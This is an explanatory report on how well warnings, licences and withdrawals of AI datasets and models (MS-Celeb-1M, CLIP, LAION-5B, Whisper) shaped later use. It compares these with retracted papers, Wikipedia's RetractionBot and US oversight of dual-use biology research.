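Withdrawal can also remove the restrictions. MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited people from distributing the dataset or its derivatives. When Microsoft took down the dataset's website, the licence disappeared with it, and Peng and colleagues could find a copy only in a web archive. They found 21 GitHub repositories offering models trained on the dataset. Only three limited the models to non-commercial use, while nine had permissive licences and nine had no licence.

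The derived datasets kept restrictions more often. Four of the seven from MS-Celeb-1M kept the non-commercial term, as did all four from DukeMTMC, whose licence required derivatives to keep the same terms. The DukeMTMC licence also remained available in the derivatives' repositories after the original site had gone. A term is plausibly more likely to survive when the licence requires people to copy it, but with so few cases other explanations are possible.

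Models may have done worse because many developers doubt that a licence on data applies to a model trained on it. Peng and colleagues read 14 online discussions about this, several of them concerning ImageNet, a large image collection that is also restricted to non-commercial use. One person said that nearly everyone assumes such licences don't apply to models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". A representative of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit that includes models trained on ImageNet, called it "a subjective matter of comfort". Peng and colleagues describe this evidence as anecdotal, but it shows that some builders had noticed the restriction and found reasons not to apply it to models. A more visible warning would have changed little for them, but a licence that explicitly mentioned trained models might have changed more.

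Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of news photographs for testing face recognition, came out in 2007 without a licence. Not until 2019 did its website carry a disclaimer warning against concluding from the dataset that a system is suitable for any commercial purpose, because the photographs lacked diversity in several respects, including who they showed. The sample datasheet for the dataset in *Datasheets for Datasets* similarly advises against high-stakes uses.

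The delay is understandable because face recognition worked so badly on ordinary photographs in 2007 that anyone was unlikely to use this test to sell a product. As the technology improved, companies began to advertise their scores. Peng and colleagues found four commercial systems marketed this way, one with a claimed accuracy of 99.88%. The disclaimer had no legal force, and customers who saw only the advertisement would not have seen it.

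Peng and colleagues conclude that creators should look after a dataset for as long as people use it, updating the warnings as new uses appear. Some creators told them that making datasets already earns too little credit, and that this duty would discourage people from doing it. A conference could help by asking authors to confirm that none of the datasets they used has been withdrawn, which takes a few minutes and doesn't depend on the creator.

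### A later count of MS-Celeb-1M projects

In December 2022 Chen and colleagues looked for projects that still used MS-Celeb-1M and found four. Peng and colleagues had found 21, so Chen and colleagues concluded that such use was declining.

The two teams searched in very different ways, however. Peng and colleagues began with six types of model that developers often train on MS-Celeb-1M. They followed links from the papers and then searched GitHub for each type by name. Chen and colleagues searched for the name of the dataset. They found only data-cleaning projects on GitHub, so they tried Google and found 13 repositories, four of which were machine learning systems that used the dataset. Their method would miss projects whose developers name the model but not its training data, and a restriction is most easily lost in those projects.

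The drop from 21 to 4 could come entirely from the change of method, though use may well have fallen by then, since newer face datasets were available and the controversy was well known. Checking how many of the original 21 repositories were still online would have given a fairer comparison. In a separate part of their survey, Chen and colleagues found withdrawn datasets in 6 of the 116 popular vision projects that named their data, or about 5%. That figure is probably more useful, because they chose the projects for their popularity rather than for a link to a withdrawn dataset.

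### Retracted papers

Journals have far more practice at withdrawing papers. When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice, usually marks the article itself, and leaves both online. The public Retraction Watch database lists the retractions. If a clear notice at the source were enough to stop people relying on a paper, citations would mostly stop after it was retracted.

*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) randomly sampled 400 papers from nearly 53,000 that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. Of the 397 listed in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, 212 (53%) were cited in work published a year or more after the retraction.

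That share overstates the problem for most of the papers, because the median paper had one late citation and a single paper received 637 of the 2,210. Some authors may have cited a paper to criticise it, or have finished writing before the retraction. Gracia tried to check this by having an AI model read a sample of the citing works, but publishers' websites blocked many attempts and the reading failed the accuracy check set in advance. Of the 24 citations the model could confirm, none mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the paper's results.

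The study also has no comparison group. Similar papers that weren't retracted might have collected many more citations, in which case retraction would have worked quite well. So the 53% shows that citation often continues after retraction, but it doesn't measure how much a retraction notice reduces citation.

Retracted papers also end up in the data developers use to train language models. Gracia estimates that one public collection of scientific papers contains about 12,200 retracted ones, and that nothing in the collection mentions the retraction for 79% of them. A chatbot trained on that collection may have learned a paper's claims but not that the paper was retracted.

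### Do automatic flags work better?

Wikipedia is a useful test case because it keeps every version of every article and uses a program called RetractionBot to mark retracted papers in reference lists. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traced 1,181 citations of retracted papers in the English edition.

Editors had added 608 of these references before the retraction. They added another 237, or 20%, after the journals had published their notices, without any warning in the text. Shi and colleagues suspect that some of these editors worked from an old saved copy or took the reference from another paper. In either case, they would not have seen the journal's page.

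Shi and colleagues counted a citation as corrected only when an editor removed it or put a warning in the article's main text, so the bot's mark did not count. Half of the citations lasted at least 3.7 years before correction. By October 2024, editors had not corrected about a third of them.

Once the bot had marked a citation, editors corrected it at 2.34 times the rate for unmarked ones, after allowing for factors such as the paper's fame and the number of people editing the page. If editors fix 10 of every 1,000 unmarked citations in a month, they would fix about 23 of every 1,000 similar marked ones. The bot's mark had the strongest association with correction of any factor in the analysis. The number of editors on a page made no clear difference.

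Comparing marked and unmarked citations can easily mislead, because the bot has more time to find a citation that sits uncorrected for years. Shi and colleagues therefore counted each citation as unmarked until the day the bot arrived. They can't rule out that the bot tended to reach citations that editors were about to fix anyway. The bot's operators could find out by holding back a random half of the marks for a few weeks and comparing the two groups.

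Every paper in the study had been retracted, so Shi and colleagues in effect compared a notice at the source with the same notice plus a flag where people were working. The result supports adding the flag, but it has to appear where people will see it. OpenAlex marks 392 of Gracia's 397 papers as retracted, yet authors still cited more than half of the sample. Many of them probably never looked the paper up in OpenAlex.

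Gracia found something similar with language models. Five models each saw 59 pairs of legal passages and had to choose the version that applies. In each pair, one passage had an official error and the other had the correction. Without labels, the models chose the corrected passage 53% of the time, barely better than chance. With a date on each passage and a label on the correction, the four larger models were right at least 99% of the time. The test was easy because the labels made the answer almost obvious, but it suggests that a chatbot can make good use of a retraction flag that comes with the text.

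An AI hosting site could run a similar bot to mark every model trained on a withdrawn dataset. The bot would need a way to identify those models. Papers have permanent identifiers that a program can match against a list of retractions, but none of the 38 datasets that Peng and colleagues checked had one. In a 2026 audit of Hugging Face, Jewitt and colleagues found that 29.6% of models were listed with the model they came from and only 7.1% with their training data. The bot would therefore miss most of the models it was meant to mark, including any whose developers left out the dataset's name because they knew it had been withdrawn.

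## Three products built on work whose authors advised against such use

Builders who receive a copy of a model or dataset without its warnings can say they didn't know about them. In three well-known cases, the builders can't easily claim this, because they had quoted the model card, sponsored the work or admitted that they knew of the flaw. Two of the cases involve OpenAI models, CLIP and the speech recogniser Whisper, and the third involves LAION-5B, a dataset of links to 5.85 billion captioned images on the web.

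### CLIP inside an image generator

In its model card, OpenAI calls every deployed use of CLIP "currently out of scope" because the model's performance depends heavily on the set of labels it has to choose from. When OpenAI had the model sort photographs of people into categories that included crime and animals, the results differed by race and gender, and the differences shifted when the categories changed. OpenAI therefore wanted thorough testing on the particular task, with a fixed set of labels. It ruled out surveillance and face recognition however well the model performed.

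A programmer could easily miss all this. The GitHub page for OpenAI's *CLIP* links to the card at the top, beside the paper and a blog post, followed by installation commands and sample code. Ecosyste.ms' *CLIP* page lists the licence as MIT, so a company could ignore the card without breaching the licence.

The best-known product to include CLIP is Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written prompts. The research group CompVis developed the first version and describes its design in the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. The half of CLIP that handles text converts the prompt into numbers, which guide a second network as it removes noise from a compressed image. A decoder then expands the result into a picture. CompVis did not retrain the CLIP part, so anyone who generates a picture with that version is running part of OpenAI's original model.

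CompVis has a good defence for using CLIP in Stable Diffusion. OpenAI's notice covered every deployed use, but its stated concern was about CLIP labelling pictures, especially pictures of people. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP only to interpret prompts, so that concern barely applies.

That defence does not work for Stable Diffusion's safety filter, a separate model for detecting sexual images that is also derived from CLIP, because it does label pictures. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, written with Hugging Face staff, quotes OpenAI's findings on race and gender and its statement that CLIP's main intended users are AI researchers, but omits the notice against deployment. The "Evaluation" section contains only the words "More information needed". An imperfect filter is probably better than none, but a builder who relies on this one needs to know how often it fails.

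Other developers have copied the notice in full. LAION trained a similar model on its own data, and its *Model Card for CLIP ViT-B/16* repeats OpenAI's wording, including a reference to "our safety assessment", although OpenAI had assessed a different model. Earlier, the card suggests using the model to guide image generation. Hugging Face lists 96 hosted apps that use LAION's model. The card for PLIP, another similar model, also has the notice. These developers kept the warning, whereas licence terms often go missing when people build on a model. However, the warning does not seem to have discouraged much building.

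CLIP's 6.4 million monthly downloads are requests for files, so they don't measure how many products contain it. Qualcomm offers its version for chips that go into cars, and one download by a carmaker could end up in thousands of vehicles or in none. To count deployments, someone would have to inspect products or ask the companies that sell them.

### LAION-5B and mixed messages

LAION, a German non-profit, gave advice of varying strength on the use of its LAION-5B dataset. In the March 2022 announcement, *LAION-5B*, Beaumont (2022) recommended the dataset for research and advised against using it for "ready-to-go industrial products", because basic research on the safety of such models was still under way. The conference paper, *LAION-5B* (2022), strongly advocated "academic use-only". The strongest warning is in the paper's supplement, *Appendix (LAION-5B)*, under question 43 of the datasheet,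 where few builders are likely to see it. The team wrote there that "under no circumstance" should anyone put a model into production using the dataset as it stood, and called doing so "neither safe nor responsible".

The licence was again permissive. LAION released its links and captions under a Creative Commons licence that, in Beaumont's words, "poses no particular restriction".

LAION's paper also gave builders some encouragement. It cited the publicly available Stable Diffusion, which CompVis had trained on parts of LAION-5B, as evidence that the dataset was useful. It listed a project on recognising facial features as another example of use, while the datasheet described the same project as showing how people could misuse the data to identify someone. The datasheet also said that the NeurIPS ethics review had found no serious ethical issues. A builder who read all of this could reasonably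 have been unsure how seriously LAION meant its advice.

Stability AI, the London company that later took over Stable Diffusion, had sponsored LAION-5B. O'Brien and Hadero (2023), in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*, report that it also helped shape the dataset's development. Someone at the company had very likely heard the advice.

CompVis's model card warns that LAION-5B includes adult images and is unsuitable for products unless builders add safety measures. The card also restricts the model to research purposes, but gives "applications in educational or creative tools" as an example of research. *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* (2022), a change to the project's files, soon replaced terms that had limited the model to research and forbidden people to pass it on. The new licence, dated 22 August 2022, allowed commercial products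 but banned a list of harmful uses.

The builders could answer that they had not used the dataset "as is". For later training they selected images that scored well for appearance and were unlikely to carry a watermark, and they provided a safety filter and a licence with restrictions. LAION's warning may have encouraged some of these precautions. But an attractive picture without a watermark can still be abusive, so most of this selection did little to reduce the hazard LAION had described.

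### What the Stanford finding changed

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (December 2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B included links to images of child sexual abuse. He compared the images with child protection groups' databases of digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Some fingerprints match only an identical file, while others still match after someone has resized or slightly altered the picture. Thiel also searched for images similar to those already found and used classifiers to pick out new candidates. According to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view the material themselves, and a Canadian child protection centre confirmed matches where it could.

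The investigation found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. That is about one confirmed image in every 5.8 million entries, far too few for a builder to find by browsing. Thiel thought these images probably contributed to image generators' ability to produce abusive pictures, but he did not argue that they alone explained it. A model can also combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned from adult pornography.

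In response to the finding, LAION withdrew its datasets the day before the report came out and, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*, asked users to stop using LAION-5B and delete their copies. LAION had already known that illegal links might remain in the data. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being 'Cleaned' of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that LAION's lead engineer had earlier told a researcher that the team had tried to remove such links but "there's no guarantee all of them are out".

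LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024, after working with Thiel's group and with child protection organisations in Britain and Canada. It had removed 2,236 links, including 1,008 that the Stanford investigation had found. Many of the removed links were probably dead already, so LAION treats the total as an upper limit on how many led to abuse images. The new versions have "research" in their names, but heise online reports that the licence is Apache 2.0, so LAION still discourages commercial use without forbidding it. LAION did add a restriction on the Hugging Face page for one of the cleaned versions, where users must agree to share their contact information.

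Builders changed more slowly. Thiel had called for hosting sites to stop offering an early, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion, which the Stanford report described as the most popular model for making explicit images. That version stayed on Hugging Face until the company Runway removed it in late August 2024, eight months after the report, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. By then many people had their own copies. "We can't take that back," an official at the Canadian centre told O'Brien and Hadero. The old dataset was still circulating too. After the clean-up, a Hugging Face employee, yjernite, posted in *Legal issue(s)* to ask someone to update or remove an upload that appeared to be the original dataset.

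Stability AI told O'Brien and Hadero that it had not released that early version, that it hosted only filtered versions, and that it had been reducing the risk of misuse since it took over development. Some of its filtering therefore came before the Stanford report. LAION's caveat or public complaints may have helped prompt that filtering, but these statements do not show which.

The order of events is clearer for LAION, which left its dataset online with general warnings for 21 months, then took it down within a day in response to a specific finding. The finding was more precise than the warnings, but it also concerned material that is a crime to possess in many countries, and reporters were about to publish the finding. An equally precise finding about, say, racist captions would probably have had less effect. Researchers had already documented racist and pornographic content in LAION's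 earlier dataset, and LAION responded with better content tags and a larger release.

### Whisper in the consulting room

Whisper converts recorded speech into text. OpenAI's guidance on using it was less restrictive than its guidance on CLIP. In Whisper's model card, OpenAI says the model could be useful to developers and strongly recommends that they test it in their own setting before deploying it. But it advises against use in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts", where errors could do serious damage. It also discloses that Whisper may write text that nobody spoke, and suggests this happens because the model is partly predicting likely next words as well as transcribing the sound.

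That card lists an Apache-2.0 licence, which contains no such limit. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that once a model is public it is "impossible to restrict access to only “intended” uses".

In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had begun using a tool that the company Nabla had built on Whisper, and that the tool had transcribed about 7 million medical visits (Burke and Schellmann, 2024, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*). The tool erased the original audio for what Nabla called "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected that "you can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth".

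The main evidence of invented text came from a study that Schellmann had co-written. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, used interviews with 437 Americans, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Their method relied on Whisper's tendency to invent something different each time:

1. They cut the recordings into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each.
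2. They sent the segments to OpenAI's hosted version of Whisper in April 2023 and again in May.
3. A program picked out segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and Whisper had written more than the person said.
4. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%.

The researchers judged 38% of the invented passages harmful. When one speaker described a boy about to take an umbrella, Whisper added that the boy had killed a number of people. In other transcripts, Whisper invented relatives or illnesses. Invented text appeared in 1.7% of transcripts for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others, and longer pauses made it more likely. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because the method misses any invented text that was the same in both months' transcripts.

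When Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 segments through Whisper again in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. Some decline was likely by chance, because they had chosen the segments for having failed before and the failures were partly random. But their totals imply that 125 of the segments had failed in both April and May, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop to 12. They attribute the improvement to an update to Whisper. They found no comparable inventions when they ran the same segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies. The comparison slightly favors those services, because the segments were ones that Whisper had gotten wrong.

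None of these tests involved Nabla's tool, and Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2024), a newsletter from a health-sector security group, warned readers not to assume that the tool had the same flaw. Nabla (2024) replied to the press coverage within two days, saying it had spent three years and $5 million retraining Whisper on 7,000 hours of medical conversations, partly to suppress invented text. According to the company, software wrote a note from each transcript, and a language model checked every fact in the note against the transcript and the patient's details. Doctors reviewed the note soon after the visit and could keep the audio if their employer and the patient agreed. Nabla said that 45,000 clinicians were using the tool and that their feedback had not shown invented text to be a significant problem.

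The doctor's review is the most important of these safeguards. The automatic check can catch a note that departs from the transcript, but not a symptom invented in the transcript itself. A doctor who has just seen the patient would probably notice an invented drug, but might miss an extra day of coughing. User complaints reveal only the errors that users notice.

Two days later Nabla (2024) reported that it had run its model on the 187 segments from *Careless Whisper*, and that reviewers who checked the results three times had found no invented text. This is useful evidence that retraining, perhaps together with OpenAI's updates, had fixed those failures. It is weak evidence of how often the tool invents text in a noisy clinic, since the segments were short interview answers and a retrained model may fail on other segments. Nabla said it was working to publish the test code, and that statement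 was still in the post in 2026. An independent trial on recorded medical visits would be far more convincing, but it would need audio that the tool normally deletes.

Nabla could also argue that it followed OpenAI's advice. It tested and adapted the model for one setting, as the card recommends, and its tool writes notes while doctors make the decisions. But doctors base later decisions partly on those notes, and OpenAI's phrase "decision-making contexts" is too vague to show whether it covers this use.

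### Advice for downloads, rules for the hosted service

OpenAI sets stricter terms for people who use Whisper through its hosted service than for those who download it. A spokesperson told Fox, in *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*, that its policies for the hosted service "prohibit use in certain high-stakes decision-making contexts", while the card for the downloadable model only "includes recommendations". OpenAI can in principle close the account of a hosted-service customer who breaks the rules, because the audio passes through its computers, but it can't cut off someone who has downloaded the model.

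This difference may matter less in practice than it seems. Fox reports that Hint Health, which makes software for clinics, added the hosted version of Whisper in 2023 so that doctors could record and transcribe consultations. Whether this broke the policy depends on which contexts "certain" covers, and Fox reports no action by OpenAI. A binding rule, like a caveat, does little if customers can't tell whether it applies to them or nobody enforces it.

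Other companies that distribute Whisper have weakened OpenAI's warning or only link to it. In its catalogue entry for *openai-whisper-large*, updated in April 2025, Microsoft advises builders to use the model "with caution in high-risk domains", whereas OpenAI had advised against using it in those domains. NVIDIA describes its version as "ready for commercial use" and links to OpenAI's card, so builders have to follow the link to find the warning.

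By 2026 researchers had better ways to reduce Whisper's invented text, but the model still produced it. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) tested Whisper on recordings that contained no speech. The large-v3 version produced text for 86.88% of them. The researchers identified patterns inside the model that accompany invented text and adjusted them as it ran, which lowered the rate to 27.33% and made the model only slightly worse at transcribing real speech. These figures are not comparable with the 1.4% in *Careless Whisper*, which used recordings of people talking, but every medical visit has silences that a builder has to handle.

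Whisper's hallucinations may also spread to other models. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers have trained newer speech models on Whisper's transcripts. OpenAI itself used an older version of Whisper to label 4 million hours of audio for training large-v3. A hospital could avoid Whisper because of the warning in its model card and still buy a product trained on Whisper's errors.

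### Why these cases can't give a failure rate

In all three cases the authors advised against a use that their own licence allowed. The builders went ahead, but they added filters, retrained the model or told users to check its output. The caveats did not stop the products from appearing, but they may have affected how the builders made them. The size of that effect is difficult to judge because each builder also had customers and journalists to worry about.

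These cases are well known because the caveats failed, so they can't show how often caveats fail. Suppose 1,000 teams consider building a product on CLIP and 300 drop the idea because of the warning in its model card. The other 700 would still supply plenty of striking examples of an ignored warning, and those examples would look the same if the warning had changed nobody's mind. Teams that drop an idea rarely announce it. LAION-5B also had many users who stayed within its authors' advice. Knowing Machines' *Models All the Way* notes that hundreds of academic projects have used the dataset, though most of those researchers would presumably have done academic work with or without the warning.

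In at least one documented case, a builder withheld a model from the public. Google trained an image generator called Imagen on a LAION dataset and decided in 2022 not to release the model. O'Brien and Hadero report that the decision followed an audit of the data that "uncovered a wide range of inappropriate content", including pornography and racist slurs. At about the same time, CompVis released another image generator, trained on similar data, with a warning about adult material in its model card.

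The Google case supports the view that specific findings influence builders, but it is weaker evidence that caveats do, because by its own explanation, Google was responding to an audit rather than to LAION's advice. Google also had more to lose from a scandal than a university group did, and it may have had commercial reasons to wait. It had already trained the model, so the audit affected the release and not the research.

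Nabla comes closer to saying that a known limitation changed its design. In a post defending itself against bad publicity, it said it had spent three years on retraining because of Whisper's "well-documented limitations." But its post *How we built the best speech to text engine for medical encounters* gives another reason, that existing services handled the names of drugs and diseases badly. Both reasons could be true. Notes from the company's design meetings would be better evidence than either post.

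To find more builders who heeded a warning, researchers would have to start with people who considered using a model or dataset, not with finished products. LAION could now do this for Re-LAION-5B, since it collects contact details from people who want access. It could write to a random sample of them a year later and ask what they had built, what they had decided against and why. The survey would still miss anyone who read the warning and did not request access.

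## How biology oversees dual-use research, and what that has changed

OpenAI and LAION could only ask builders to avoid certain uses, because their licences allowed those uses. Biologists who work with dangerous pathogens answer to overseers who can refuse them money, a laboratory licence or publication. These overseers worry most about dual-use research of concern, which is life-sciences research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. For example, an experiment on how a virus spreads could help a vaccine designer or a terrorist. If caveats in AI fail mainly because nobody has to obey them, oversight in biology should change what researchers do much more. Most of the evidence on whether it does comes from the United States.

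### Where someone can step in

A project in biology can meet up to five kinds of control, roughly in this order:

1. A funding agency can refuse to pay for an experiment, or pay only if the researchers change it.
2. A committee at the researchers' own institution can examine the plan. Many US biosafety committees work under guidelines that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, introduced nearly 50 years ago for work with altered DNA. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending them to all biological hazards.
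3. The government can decide which laboratories and people may hold a pathogen.
4. Journal editors can send a manuscript to security experts, ask for changes or reject it.
5. Authors can leave out a detail, or a government can classify the work.

Laboratory licensing in the United States grew out of a 1995 purchase that *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) describes. Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, used a forged letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria from a supplier. When he phoned to complain about slow delivery, he described his planned experiments, and the staff became suspicious. Police found the vials, unopened, in the glove compartment of his car. No law prohibited him from having the bacteria, and he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

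From 1997, laboratories had to register if they sent or received any pathogen or toxin on an official list. After the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, the FBI asked for the names of all laboratories that held the bacterium. The register was probably incomplete, because laboratories that had only kept old samples had never needed to register. Congress then required laboratories to register if they held or used anything on the list, and barred several groups of people from access, including anyone convicted of a serious crime. By the end of 2012, the scheme covered more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people.

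These licensing rules are unusual because they have the force of law. Most other US rules are conditions of federal grants. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, no overarching federal law on laboratory safety carries enforceable penalties, and federal policy generally doesn't cover privately funded research.

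### The H5N1 papers

After 2001, scientists began to discuss reviewing ideas as well as materials. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) traces how this happened. In 2003, a group of 32 journal editors, mostly based in the United States, agreed to change or reject papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefits. The Fink report, which the US National Academies released late that year and published in 2004, recommended that safety committees review seven kinds of experiment in advance, including attempts to make a pathogen spread more easily or to make a vaccine ineffective. The US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which proposed a review process in 2007. Successive administrations had still not formally responded to the proposal when two manuscripts on bird flu arrived in late 2011.

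The H5N1 strain had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Groups led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had produced forms that could spread through the air between mammals. They had already submitted their results to *Science* and *Nature*. The dispute that followed, which Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, also recounts, was largely about who should decide and when:

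- In late 2011 US officials asked the board for advice. It recommended that the journals publish the papers without certain details that could help someone misuse the work. It had no legal power to insist.
- In January 2012 the lead researchers and 37 colleagues agreed to stop this kind of experiment for 60 days.
- In February the World Health Organization held a meeting at which participants heard unpublished information about the experiments. They favoured full publication, once the organisers had dealt with how to explain the work to the public.
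- In March the board considered revised versions of the papers and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to support full publication of one paper and by 12 to 6 to support the other. The journals published both.

The board explained that new information had made immediate misuse seem less likely and the benefits to public health greater. One member disagreed in a letter that later leaked, complaining of a "bias toward finding a solution" that would get the board out of a difficult situation. Both accounts could be partly true. The original advice was also hard to carry out because it was a compromise that the rules didn't provide for. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, a US directive from 1985 treats basic research as either open or classified, with nothing in between. Classifying the papers was impractical because the researchers had done the work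 in unclassified laboratories.

The altered viruses already existed by the time the board saw the manuscripts. Removing a paragraph could have made the work harder to repeat, but it could not have prevented the experiments or made them safer. An agency that had read the proposal years earlier could have asked for a different experiment.

The voluntary pause had a more definite effect than the advice. The 60 days became a year, during which the signatories did none of these experiments. No law required them to stop, but they also decided when to start again. They announced the end of the pause in January 2013, after some countries had met their conditions for safe work.

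In October 2014 the White House imposed a second, longer pause, suspending funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Earlier that year, federal laboratories had disclosed that they had shipped live anthrax bacteria by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu culture with H5N1, though none of these lapses involved making a pathogen more dangerous. An agency head could exempt a project from the suspension if it was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. The suspension lasted until December 2017.

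### Policies from 2012 to 2024

Most later US policies moved the decision to the funding stage. They differ mainly in what triggers extra review and who does it.

| Year | What triggers extra scrutiny | Who reviews or decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Work with any of 15 listed agents that could produce any of seven effects | The funding agency |
| 2014 | The same combinations | The researchers' institution as well |
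| 2017 | Work reasonably expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic | A health department panel advises the agency |
| 2024 | A wider range of dual-use and pandemic-related work | The institution, the agency and, for the riskiest work, the department |
| 2026 | Seven outcomes with any biological agent, if the consequences for society could be serious | The government bans funding, and an independent body reviews uncertain cases |

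According to Epstein, the 2012 policy would have flagged the H5N1 experiments when the researchers first proposed them. An agency could then have asked for a plan to reduce the risks or declined to fund them.

A set of rules for H5N1 research followed in 2013. Under a condition that Epstein calls the "No Blue Sky" principle, researchers could make a more transmissible virus only if something like it could evolve naturally. Otherwise the laboratory would be the only likely source of the disease it was studying. Epstein criticises the 2024 policy for leaving this condition out. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control, gave that policy an A minus, but told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the *New York Times* that the public should get more detail about risky projects.

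The 2024 policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but President Trump ordered a replacement that month, so researchers never had to follow it for long.

### The 2026 ban

The United States Government (2026) released the replacement, *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on 28 July. The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which it defines by result instead of by a list of germs. The ban covers work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be serious. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, defeating immunity or treatment, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The ban also covers mirror organisms, which are microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. Separately, the government will not fund life-sciences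 research in countries it lists as a concern, or research abroad by listed institutions or people.

Research that only might produce one of the seven outcomes can still receive money if an independent body concludes that it falls outside the ban. The process depends on a series of written assurances:

1. Before applying, the lead researcher decides whether the project meets either definition and attests to the answer in writing.
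2. If it might, the researcher and a committee at the institution weigh its risks and benefits. If an agency is interested, they write a fuller assessment and a plan for reducing the risks.
3. The institution attests that the researcher has classified the project correctly, and a designated official certifies the application.
4. The agency checks these statements and sends uncertain cases to the independent body, which should normally respond within 90 days.

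The independent body can audit up to 25% of researchers' statements that their project raises no concern. Researchers who deliberately make a false statement can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years. Those who fail to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result can face the same penalties. NeurIPS authors also complete a checklist about their own work, but they face very little penalty for a wrong answer.

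Almost all of the policy's requirements apply before the experiment, and it requires much less at publication. If a journal asks authors to identify such research in their cover letter, they must describe their precautions and the project's review status. Journals "should consider" setting up their own procedures, and editors "could consider" a stricter review. Authors can also agree to some limits earlier, such as warning a publisher before submission, in their plan for reducing risks. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the health department's summary, states that the policy isn't intended to impede publishing.

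Contradictions in the text will make the policy hard to apply. One passage gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 120. The policy allows "potential" gain-of-function work after review, yet says the plan researchers must submit for that review is not a plan for carrying out such work. Lipsitch thinks the policy could be anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

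### How often reviewers find a problem

Editors and funders have flagged very few projects. Rappert collected most of the available figures, and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted the reviews under the 2017 policy.

| Who was looking | What they looked at | Number singled out |
|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals, after 2003 | 16,000 manuscripts | 3 |
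| Nature Publishing Group, 2005 to 2008 | 74,000 biology manuscripts | 28 |
| Wellcome Trust, 2009 to early 2014 | Grant applications | 2 |
| NIH, early 2012 | 785 projects using high-consequence pathogens or toxins | 10 |
| US health department, from 2017 to GAO's count | Proposals that agencies referred | 3 |

Nature's publisher flagged about one manuscript in 2,600 for dual-use concerns and rejected none of them on those grounds. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, turned down both of its flagged applications on scientific grounds. Rappert found no formal civilian review since 2003 that ultimately judged the risks of a piece of research to outweigh its benefits. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists famous disputes over work on the 1918 flu virus, two kinds of bird flu and horsepox. The editors and advisers eventually agreed to publish all of that work.

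When a paper was disputed, editors usually asked its authors to add more about their safety precautions, and often published an editorial on the scientific value of the work. These additions may do more to reassure readers than to protect anyone.

Most biology manuscripts probably have nothing to do with weapons or pandemics, but these numbers may also be small because many journals weren't looking for dangerous research. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey of 400 life-sciences journals by Resnik and colleagues, in which only 7.7% of the 155 that replied had a written policy on dual-use papers. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term. Another seemed to think that a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review.

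Rappert gives further reasons why even a willing reviewer might find nothing of concern. Researchers often have to identify the danger in their own work, which they may not recognise and have little incentive to report. Reviewers tend to assume that research will bring benefits but want evidence that it could cause harm. They also judge one experiment at a time. Each paper usually adds only a little to what others have published, so its authors can fairly say that the dangerous knowledge was already available. Rappert suggests asking earlier which lines of research deserve funding.

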